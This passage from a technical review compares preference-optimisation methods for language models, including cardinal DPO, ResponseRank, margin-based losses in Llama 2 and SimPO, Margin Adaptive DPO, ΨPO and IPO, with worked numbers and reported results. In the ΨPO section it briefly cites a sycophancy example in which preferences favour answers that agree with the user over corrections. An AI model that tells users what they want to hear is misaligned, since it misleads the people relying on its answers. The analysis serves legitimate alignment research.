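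In one pair with a high amount, 6.34, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair with a low amount, 0.13, both answers correctly explained what a nuclear family is. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put different raters on a common scale. Several people rated a small set of pairs, and these raters agreed about 67% of the time.

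Cardinal DPO (CDPO) trains on these amounts. If w is the amount for a pair, the loss is

(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) − w)²

The squared error replaces the link function, so the implicit rewards now have to differ by w, whatever share of raters would choose each answer. The exponential conversion remains, so reaching that difference multiplies the chosen answer's odds by exp(w/β). The researchers rescaled the amounts to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry scores, so that β had a similar effect in both methods.

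On held-out pairs, CDPO's implicit rewards predicted the amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, although CDPO had the advantage of being trained on them. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, and count this against Bradley–Terry. That evidence is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in choices about a given pair but assumes nothing about how score differences vary across pairs.

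Three experiments then tested whether CDPO trains better policies. In the first, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to judge the models as a whole. The raters also compared the answers to each prompt and gave an amount. DPO used the choices and CDPO the amounts to set a single number, the weight on each model in a mixture. Across 401 cases, CDPO gave more weight to the model the rater preferred 90.3% of the time, and DPO 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was correct 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the rater liked both models equally.

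The second experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. CDPO received the exact score difference for each pair, while DPO received only which response scored higher. When each method was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. The advantage came mainly from pairs with medium or large score differences. These conditions were ideal for CDPO, because its strength labels contained no noise and came from the same model that scored the results.

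The third experiment repeated this training with the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

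Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and separated substance from style. CDPO ranked about as many pairs correctly as DPO, but more of the important ones, as the theory predicts. But both methods were close to chance overall, and the paper gives standard errors only for the first experiment. The results also changed sharply with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both ranked 34% correctly. CDPO scored at least as high as DPO on all three pair-ranking measures at each β, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

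### Learning from the order of strengths

An amount of money or a response time may be too noisy to use as a number but still show which of two preferences is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only this order. The method starts with ordinary comparisons and a strength signal for each, such as response time or agreement among raters.

It first sorts the comparisons into strata, groups within which the signal should mean the same thing. For example, response times are easier to compare within one rater's work because some people read faster than others. Within each stratum, it ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and adds an artificial item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. Every other item's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

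The reward model then learns leads that make this ranking likely. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a ranking by filling the places from the top down. Each place goes to one of the remaining items with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose a rater chose quickly in one comparison and slowly in another, and the reward model gives them leads of 2.20 and 1.10. The exponentials are 9 and 3, and the artificial item's is 1. The probability of the observed ranking is

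9/(9 + 3 + 1) × 3/(3 + 1) = 0.52

If the leads were swapped, the probability would be 3/13 × 9/10 = 0.21. Training therefore favours a larger lead for the quicker choice, without anyone specifying how much larger. The artificial item makes the loss depend on which option was chosen in each comparison, because a comparison with a negative lead would rank below that item.

If a stratum contains only one comparison with lead d, the probability is exp(d)/(exp(d) + 1), which is σ(d). The method then reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with ones that don't. In larger strata, the fitted scores generally differ from Bradley–Terry scores, so anyone who switches methods may need to adjust λ.

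Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on synthetic datasets of 50 training pairs, with simulated raters who worked at different speeds. It matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. When choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and response times were noisy, ResponseRank predicted 80.8% of new pairs correctly, compared with 76.9% for Bradley–Terry. Putting all raters in one stratum lowered its accuracy to 71.0%, so the method depends heavily on grouping them sensibly.

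They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four ratings each. The training label for each pair came from one randomly chosen rating. These are the average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench:

| Strength signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
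| Stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because MultiPref's recorded times include the time raters spent justifying their choices and answering other questions. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. Agreement gave a clear improvement and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it requires four ratings of each pair, so a developer who pays for every rating would not save money this way.

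The ranking loss seems to account for much of this gain. When the researchers gave Bradley–Terry the same agreement scores as soft labels, which replace a certain win with a probability, its RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The ranking loss is sensitive to noise, though. It did worse than Bradley–Terry when the researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, but rankings of only two comparisons held up much better.

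Agreement also has part of the original problem, because raters agree about both the spelling error and the medical advice. Kaufmann and colleagues' measure counts a clear preference twice as much as a slight one, so it can distinguish the spelling error from the medical advice only if raters mark the preference about spelling as slight. They did not train a language model against these reward models. They did train policies on small simulated control tasks, where ResponseRank generally helped, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

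### When binary choices recover a better ranking

More detailed labels can also make a ranking worse. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) study comparisons in which raters grade how much better the winner is from 1 to K, with no ties. A simple counting method ranks items by the sum of their grades, with losses counted as negative. Xu and colleagues prove that replacing every grade with 1 makes ranking errors less likely once there are enough comparisons, and that the error rate with these binary choices becomes negligible relative to the error rate with grades as the number of comparisons grows.

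For example, suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and each rater also grades the strength of their preference from 1 to 4, with every grade equally likely whichever answer they choose. After 100 comparisons, a normal approximation gives about a 2% chance that the binary count puts B ahead and a 3% chance that the sum of the grades does. The grades add variation to the total but no information about which answer is better.

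This result depends on the model of how raters assign grades. If Y is the grade, negative when A loses, and d is A's true lead, the model is

P(Y = k) ∝ exp(φ(sign(k) · d) + ψ(k))

Here φ is an increasing function, and ψ gives the same value for k and −k. The first term depends only on which answer wins, and the second only on the grade. So once the winner is known, a barely better answer is as likely to receive the top grade as a much better one. Xu and colleagues support the model with data on basketball results, film ratings and chatbot answers, in which large margins are rarer than small ones. But that pattern doesn't show that margins are unrelated to the true difference.

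Under this model, the binary choices contain all the information in the data about d, so a maximum-likelihood fit would give the same scores with or without the grades. The theorem therefore shows the harm done by adding up uninformative grades as if they were points. A method that models the grades can avoid this harm.

Xu and colleagues also tested the counting method on film ratings from MovieLens, using differences between a user's ratings as grades. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the comparisons to decide which film people preferred and tried to predict the rest. Binary counts predicted significantly better than graded ones. But the test only scored whether the predicted film won each comparison, and a majority count is a natural way to predict that. The test did not measure whether either method recovered how much better people thought one film was.

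Grades are more useful if they depend on the true difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal regression, which divides the scale of score differences into intervals, one for each grade. The model learns the boundaries from the data, and noise in the rater's judgement can push a comparison into a neighbouring interval. Other methods, including some used in work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, treat grades as margins or loss weights.

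Suppose raters call A "much better" when its lead plus noise exceeds 2. With a true lead of 4.60, only 1% of raters choose B, but 7% either choose B or call A only slightly better. Because this second group is larger, estimating the lead takes fewer comparisons. If the boundary is known, a standard error of 0.5 takes about 62 comparisons, instead of 404 with a binary choice. At larger leads, almost everyone gives the top grade, and the number of comparisons needed again grows exponentially.

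On held-out data, Afsharrad and colleagues predicted about 85% of grades to within one level. This standard is fairly loose, since it counts a prediction of "slightly better" as correct when the rater said "better". The method also needs regularisation to keep the scale finite. Without it, once every training comparison falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same factor can keep lowering the loss.

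A method can recover the order of answers and still get the distances between their scores wrong. Suppose three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 5, and a reward model gives them 0, 4 and 5. Kaufmann and colleagues measure this error with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted score differences. For the three pairs of answers here, it is about −0.04, so the predicted distances are almost uncorrelated with the true ones. As with the classifier's scores, the error wouldn't affect best-of-N sampling, but RLHF at λ = 1 would multiply the middle answer's odds over the worst one by 55 instead of 2.7.

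## Margins that demand a larger score gap

When raters grade how much better the chosen answer is, a developer can use the grade by adding a margin to the loss. Let Δ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. With a margin m, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

When m = 0, the loss is the ordinary logistic loss. With m = 1, a lead of 3 gives the same loss as a lead of 2 without a margin. The gradient on each score has magnitude σ(m − Δ), where Δ is the lead, so a margin lets pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly keep a strong influence on training. At a lead of 1.10, the magnitude is 0.25 without a margin, 0.48 with a margin of 1, and 0.87 with a margin of 3. It falls to one half when the lead equals the margin and shrinks further beyond that but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap even after the lead passes the margin.

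### The fitted gap

If every rater chooses the same answer, the lead grows without limit, and a margin only makes it grow faster. When raters disagree, the margin also changes where the lead settles. Suppose a share p of raters choose A, the rest choose B, and the same margin applies to both choices. If Δ is now A's lead, the fit settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ)

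Writing o for the raters' odds p/(1 − p) turns this into a quadratic equation in exp(Δ), whose positive solution is

exp(Δ) = [e^m (o − 1) + √(e^(2m) (o − 1)² + 4o)] / 2

RLHF at λ = 1 multiplies the policy's odds of giving the higher-scoring response rather than the lower-scoring one by e raised to the score gap. At p = 0.75, a margin of 1 raises the fitted gap from 1.10 to 1.78, which raises this factor from 3 to 5.9.

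| Win probability p | Gap, no margin | Gap, m = 1 | Gap, m = 3 | Factor, no margin | Factor, m = 1 | Factor, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 | 3 | 5.9 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 | 9 | 22 | 161 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 | 99 | 267 | 1,968 |

A margin of m doesn't change the score gap for an evenly split pair, and it adds almost exactly m to the gap when the preference is nearly certain. Small gaps grow by the largest proportion. For the policy, a margin of 1 has the same effect as lowering λ from 1 to 0.62 at p = 0.75, but only to 0.82 at p = 0.99, so no single change to λ can undo the margin for every pair. At λ = 0.1, a margin of 1 raises the factor for a 75% preference from 59,049 to about 55 million.

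The gap widens because the predicted probabilities no longer add up to one. With equal scores and m = 1, the loss uses a probability of 0.27 for a win by A and 0.27 for a win by B. The missing 0.46 behaves like the probability of a tie. The data contain no ties, so once raters lean towards one answer, a wider gap fits the data better. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) note in *SimPO* that the Bradley–Terry literature has a similar term, called home advantage. But the margin always counts against whichever answer won, whereas home advantage goes to a side known before the match, so the two teams' probabilities still add up to one.

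Margins can also make the best score gaps for different pairs inconsistent with each other. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, ordinary Bradley–Terry scores fit all three rates exactly. With a margin of 1, the best gaps for the three pairs taken separately are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. But the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, which would be 3.56, so training has to compromise.

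If the margin depends on how strongly each rater prefers an answer, instead of being the same for every comparison of a pair, it can add information that the choices alone lack. Suppose half the raters call A significantly better, with a margin of 3, and the other half call B slightly better, with a margin of 1. The loss is then lowest when A scores 1 point higher than B, which is half the difference between the margins. Without margins, both answers would get the same score. However, the raters' grades only show the order of preference strengths, and the developer decides how many points each grade is worth.

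### Llama 2 and the rating-based margin

Meta used margins of this kind to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), raters chose between two answers and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta compared two sets of margins with the plain loss for the reward model that scores helpfulness. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are the shares of held-out pairs that each version ranked correctly:

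| Rating of the pair | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped most on the pairs with the largest margins, but the average gain was only half a point, and the ablation has no error bars. Tripling the margins added at most 0.3 points and made results on the closest pairs slightly worse.

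Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it does not reflect changes in the gap between scores. *Llama 2* reports that margins pushed the scores towards two separate clusters, and that large margins did so more strongly. It warns that PPO can be sensitive to such a shift. In the derivation, for a pair that 90% of raters would decide the same way, a margin of 3 raises the policy's odds factor at λ = 1 from 9 to 161. Adding a margin without changing λ therefore also makes the trained policy more extreme.

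*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model trained with a rating-based margin, and its general formula includes a coefficient that scales all the margins. The practice did not spread much further. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing smaller improvements at larger scale, and that most developers discard the grades and keep only which answer won. A trend in the Llama 2 data may have contributed. As the chat models improved from one round of data collection to the next, raters marked more pairs as negligibly different and fewer as significantly different, so fewer pairs called for a large margin.

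### Weighting a pair instead of giving it a margin

A grade can also multiply the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, call this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −w · log σ(Δ)

Here w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times. If the raters who prefer A and those who prefer B give the same grade, the weight doesn't change the fitted lead, and a 75% preference for A still gives it a lead of 1.10. But if half the raters call A much better and half call B slightly better, A's wins count three times as much as B's, and its lead becomes log 3, or 1.10.

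The weight and the margin also act at different stages of training. This table shows the push on each score for a pair rated "much better":

| Current lead of the chosen answer | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The weight has the most effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, where the unmodified gradient is already near its maximum and a margin can add almost nothing. The margin mostly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and Wang and colleagues worry that a high loss on these could move the model away from correct predictions. A pair's own gradient always raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, so any such harm would have to come through other pairs that share the network's parameters.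 Wang and colleagues also expect weighting to be more robust to labelling mistakes, because raters make most of their mistakes on pairs that differ only slightly, and those pairs get the lowest weight.

To compare the losses, the researchers needed answers that had been both compared in pairs and rated individually. Answers in the HelpSteer2 dataset already had individual helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and three to five people graded each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades, removed pairs on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear preference, and used the remaining 6,766 pairs to train reward models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. The alternative to Bradley–Terry was a regression model, trained to predict each answer's own rating by minimising the squared error.

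| Training method | RewardBench, trained from the base model | RewardBench, started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | – |

When training began from the base model, the margin did not improve the overall score. It raised accuracy on safety pairs from 90.5% to 94.6% but lowered it on reasoning pairs from 97.9% to 94.8%. When training began from the regression model, which already scored 93.0%, the scaled loss improved on that score, but the plain loss and the margin did not. Extrapolating the scaled model's weights then raised the score to 94.1%.

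These differences are small, and they are harder to interpret because the researchers used RewardBench both to select checkpoints and to rank the models. For each Bradley–Terry run, they tested up to four checkpoints on the benchmark and reported the best. The ordering is plausible but not firmly established.

The choice between regression and Bradley–Terry also affects how scores are later converted into a policy. The regression model's predictions mostly stay between 0 and 4, so at λ = 1 the score difference between two answers can change the policy's odds by a factor of about 55 at most. The best Bradley–Terry model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7. Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore require very different values of λ.

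Wang and colleagues also put the three losses into DPO, using the policy's implicit rewards as the scores:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | β chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 40.4% | 52.8% | 0.01 |
| DPO with margin | 41.1% | 52.6% | 0.001 |
| Scaled DPO | 41.0% | 52.9% | 0.001 |

With a standard error of about 1.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and a confidence interval of nearly 3 points either way on Arena-Hard, the three are indistinguishable. The small β may be one reason. At β = 0.001, the chosen answer's log-ratio would have to exceed the rejected answer's by 1,000 before the implicit rewards differed by 1. While a policy remains far from this point, the loss pushes on it with a nearly constant strength of 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 for margins of 1, 2 and 3, so the margin probably did little more than weight the updates mildly.

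### SimPO's fixed margin

SimPO gives every pair the same margin, so the data need no grades. It also drops DPO's reference policy and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. If |y| is the number of tokens in y, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β/|chosen| · log π(chosen) − β/|rejected| · log π(rejected) − m)

Meng and colleagues write γ for the margin. They wanted the training score to resemble the quantity that guides generation. In DPO, an answer can have the higher implicit reward and still be less likely under the trained policy, because the reward is relative to the reference model. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit rewards ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability.

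*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work to show that SimPO's margin partly stands in for the missing reference policy. In a version of DPO that also averages over tokens, the reference policy's terms subtract a margin from the gap. This margin is β times the chosen answer's average log-probability under the reference minus the rejected answer's. It therefore differs from pair to pair and is negative when the reference favours the rejected answer. SimPO replaces it with a constant.

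The experiments used 7- and 8-billion-parameter Mistral and Llama 3 models, starting either from base models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves or from released instruct models. For the instruct models, they sampled five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and worst as the training pair. SimPO beat DPO and seven other methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, by 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best alternative. An ablation on the Mistral models separated the effect of the margin from that of averaging:

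| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO with m = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

The margin accounted for most of SimPO's lead over DPO on the base model but little of it on the instruct model. Averaging mattered more than the margin on both models, and policies trained without averaging produced long, repetitive answers.

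As the margin m grew, the policy's scores ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to choosing m. The chosen answers also became less likely. The gap can widen while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset.

β and m have to be tuned together, because the gap in average log-probability at which a pair meets its margin is m/β. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and m = 1, the gap is 0.5 per token, which adds up to 100 for two answers of 200 tokens each. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the loss as pushing until the gap reaches m/β, whether or not the chosen answer is factually correct. The concern about facts is fair, since nothing in the loss depends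 on them, but the push doesn't end there. At m/β it is still at half its maximum.

Changing β also changes how much each pair affects training. Fan and colleagues show that a larger β strengthens the gradient on wrongly ranked pairs but weakens it on pairs that are well separated. Without the margin, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 0.5 per token has a gradient of 0.38 at β = 5 and 0.07 at β = 10.

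To study the margin, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on pairs with small quality gaps and on pairs with large ones. GPT-4 judged the results:

| Data | β | Win rate at m = 6 | Win rate at m = 3 | Win rate at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quality gaps | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Large quality gaps | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the right margin depends on the gaps in the data, but the two rows also differ in β. On the small-gap data, a margin m of 6 requires a log-probability difference (m/β) of 3 per token, so the typical token of the chosen answer must be about 20 times as likely as that of the rejected one. On the large-gap data, the same margin requires a difference of only 0.6 per token. The collapse in the first row may therefore come from the extreme value of m/β as much as from the type of data.

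### A target that depends on a reward model's gap

A constant margin ignores how different two answers are. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, first trains an ordinary reward model and then uses its score gap h for each pair, which is negative if the reward model disagrees with the label. The method weights the DPO loss by

w(h) = σ(c · h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and 1 otherwise

The threshold τ separates close pairs from easy ones. The coefficient c depends on the size of h. It is above 1 for close pairs, equals 1 at τ, and is below 1 for easy pairs. Although w is a weight, it changes the gap that the policy learns, because its value depends on which answer won.

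Suppose 75% of raters prefer response A to response B, the reward model has learned the correct gap of h = 1.10, and c = 2. The weight is σ(2.20)/σ(1.10) = 0.90/0.75 = 1.2 when A wins and 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 when it loses. Multiplying each weight by how often that outcome occurs gives 0.90 and 0.10, so DPO trains as if 90% of raters preferred A. The gap in implicit rewards becomes c · h = 2.20. Halving β without the weights would give the same policy for this pair.

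Rho states this target for easy pairs too, where c below 1 should shrink the gap. But above τ the cap sets the weight of a losing favourite to 1, which changes the balance. The target then becomes

log(σ(c · h) · (1 + e^h))

which is never more than log 2, or 0.69, below h. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, it is 7.98 instead of 4. The method therefore amplifies close preferences strongly but barely lowers the target for easy ones. Easy pairs do count for less in training, but the weight on a correct label never drops below one half.

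Rho tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 97,712 training pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The net win rate, wins minus losses, was 31 to 35 points against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Against β-DPO, which adjusts β from batch to batch, it was 2 to 11 points. An ablation compared three policies with the untrained model:

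| Version | Net win rate over the untrained model |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42% to 45% |
| Only dampening easy pairs | 48% to 52% |
| Only amplifying close pairs | 80% to 83% |

In a direct comparison, the full method and the amplifying version roughly tied, except when the policy always chose its most likely next token. In that case, the full method was 5.2 points ahead. Dampening played a small role, which fits how little the targets of easy pairs changed.

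Some of amplification's success may come from filtering labels. At c = 4 and a gap of 1.10, a label that contradicts the reward model counts 0.05 times as much as in DPO, and one that agrees counts 1.3 times as much. This helps if many of the contradicting labels are mistakes, but it removes almost all of a minority's influence if those labels reflect the minority's different preferences. The experiments don't include DPO trained on labels corrected by the same reward model, which would show how much of the gain comes from filtering. They also cover only one task and one family of models, as Rho acknowledges.

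### A margin without β

Fan and colleagues respond to the difficulty of tuning SimPO by removing β. Let a(y) be the answer's average log-probability per token. The method, ξ-DPO, measures a pair's gap as a ratio:

g = (a(chosen) − a(rejected)) / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|

Multiplying both averages by β would leave g unchanged. Since log-probabilities are never positive, g always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

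loss = LeakyReLU(ξ − g)²

where ξ is the margin. LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size. Pairs below the margin therefore push with a strength proportional to their shortfall, while pairs above it have almost no effect. Unlike the logistic loss, this one has a definite target, as does IPO, a DPO variant with a fixed target gap. During training, the denominator of g counts as a constant in the gradient.

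If the chosen answer has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and the rejected one −0.5, then g = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Averages of −0.03 and −0.05 give the same ratio, although the difference per token is ten times smaller. If both answers are 200 tokens long, the chosen one is e⁴⁰ times as likely as the rejected one under the policy in the first case and e⁴ times as likely in the second. The ratio is easy to compare across datasets, but it doesn't correspond to a particular win probability or odds between answers.

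A developer sets ξ by calculating g for every training pair under the initial model and taking a high percentile of the results. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile if a strong reward model built the dataset, because such models can pair answers of similar quality, and the 99.9th percentile if a weaker one did. The resulting margins were 0.28 and 0.35 for two datasets built with strong reward models, and 0.45 and 0.9 for two built with weaker ones. For the ratio g to reach 0.9, the rejected answer's average log-probability must be 19 times as far below zero as the chosen answer's, so with a margin of 0.9 practically every pair stays active throughout training.

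These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. AlphaDPO is a variant of SimPO that gives each pair its own margin, based on a reference policy.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 40.2% | 43.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Instruct | 20.3% | 30.2% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, stronger reward model | 51.9% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
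| Gemma 2 Instruct | 70.4% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 2 to 3 points each time. If the standard errors resemble the 1.7 points that Wang and colleagues found on this benchmark, no single one of these leads is conclusive, though their consistency counts in the method's favour. Its practical advantage is that it replaces a search over two settings with a rule. Moving the percentile from 95 to 90, or from 99.9 to 97, cost about one point.

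The treatment of pairs above the margin strongly affected the results. A plain squared error, which pulls wide gaps back down to ξ, lowered the win rate of the Llama model trained on the stronger reward model's data from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before any preference training. An ordinary ReLU, which completely ignores pairs above the margin, gave a win rate of 57.2%.

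## Which function of the win probability the policy is rewarded for

RLHF normally rewards the policy with the reward model's score, which under the Bradley–Terry model measures log-odds. Developers could instead reward it with the win probability itself, the logarithm of that probability, or any other function that rises with it. Against a fixed opponent, all of these functions rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, but they space the answers differently, and the exponential conversion depends on that spacing.

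### The ΨPO objective

Azar and colleagues put these choices into one formula. Let Ψ (psi) be any function of the win probability that never decreases, and let μ be the distribution that supplies the opposing answers, usually the model that generated the preference data. ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

(average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here p(y ≻ y′) is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′. The policy supplies y, and μ supplies y′. Averaging over the opponents first gives each answer a single reward:

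g(y) = average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over answers y′ from μ

The objective is then RLHF's with g in place of the reward model's score, so its solution has the same form: π⋆(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(g(y)/λ). This is true whether or not preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

RLHF corresponds to the choice Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of y beating y′ is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over the opponents gives

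g(y) = r(y) − (average score of the answers from μ)

The second term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cannot affect the policy. The optimal policy is therefore the same as for RLHF and DPO, which share an optimum.

The first step of the proof fails when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy example, the average log-odds favoured answers that agreed with the user, while the fitted scores favoured corrections, so a policy rewarded for true log-odds would differ from one trained by RLHF. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF still share an optimum in such cases, as long as some finite scores minimise the Bradley–Terry loss.

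### A pair with a certain winner

If raters always prefer A to B, the log-odds is infinite. Dividing it by λ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never gives answer B, however large λ is. At λ = 10, a 99.9% preference doubles the policy's odds of giving A over B and a 99.9999% preference quadruples them, but a 100% preference makes them infinite.

Few preferences are truly unanimous, but they often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of raters prefer A, three raters chosen at random will all pick it 51% of the time. Most datasets compare each pair only once, so the observed win rate is always 0 or 1. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits such data, because minimising its loss pushes the rejected answer's probability towards zero whatever the KL coefficient.

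They tested this on a toy problem with three answers, a, b and c, and one comparison of each pair. Answer a won both of its comparisons, and b beat c. DPO converged to a policy that always gave a, at every coefficient they tried. They also warn of the opposite failure, in which an answer that has never won ends up with zero probability. They expect this to be more common in real data, where most answers appear in very few comparisons. Such data provide little evidence about each answer, which is a reason to keep the policy close to the reference.

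RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so it could have the same problem. Azar and colleagues think that underfitting protects it. Infinite scores would minimise the reward model's loss, but regularisation keeps the scores finite, so λ can still limit how far training shifts the policy. For example, if the reward model gives the winner of a unanimous comparison a lead of 3, training multiplies the winner's odds by 20 at λ = 1 and by only 1.35 at λ = 10. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so a growing lead always makes the policy more extreme, unless the developer stops training early. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by varying how closely a reward model fits its data.

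### IPO's bounded reward

Azar and colleagues address this by choosing a bounded Ψ. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so an answer's reward is its average win probability against μ. Rewards then lie between 0 and 1, and training can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most exp(1/λ).

Suppose again that A always beats B, and that both μ and the reference policy give the two answers equally often. Half the time A is compared with itself, which counts as a win probability of 0.5, so A's average win probability is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The optimal policy gives A with probability σ(0.5/λ), which is 51% at λ = 10, 62% at λ = 1 and 99.3% at λ = 0.1. With log-odds as the reward, this probability would be 100% in all three cases.

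IPO can learn from labels directly, as DPO does. Let h be the difference between two answers' log-ratios:

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′))

The exponential solution requires h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/λ for every pair, so training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The average win probabilities on the right are unknown. But Azar and colleagues prove that the label can replace g(y) − g(y′), with 1 for a win by y and 0 for a loss. When both answers come independently from μ, this changes the average loss only by a constant. Each comparison then counts once in each order. In one order the target for h is 1/λ, and in the other it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, apart from a constant,

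loss = (h(chosen, rejected) − 1/(2λ))²

Each label therefore pulls the gap towards a finite target, which is 5 at λ = 0.1. If a share p of raters choose A and the prompt has only these two answers, the opposing labels balance at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2λ). When 75% of raters choose A and λ = 0.1, the gap is 2.5, which multiplies A's odds by about 12, whereas RLHF multiplies them by 59,049.

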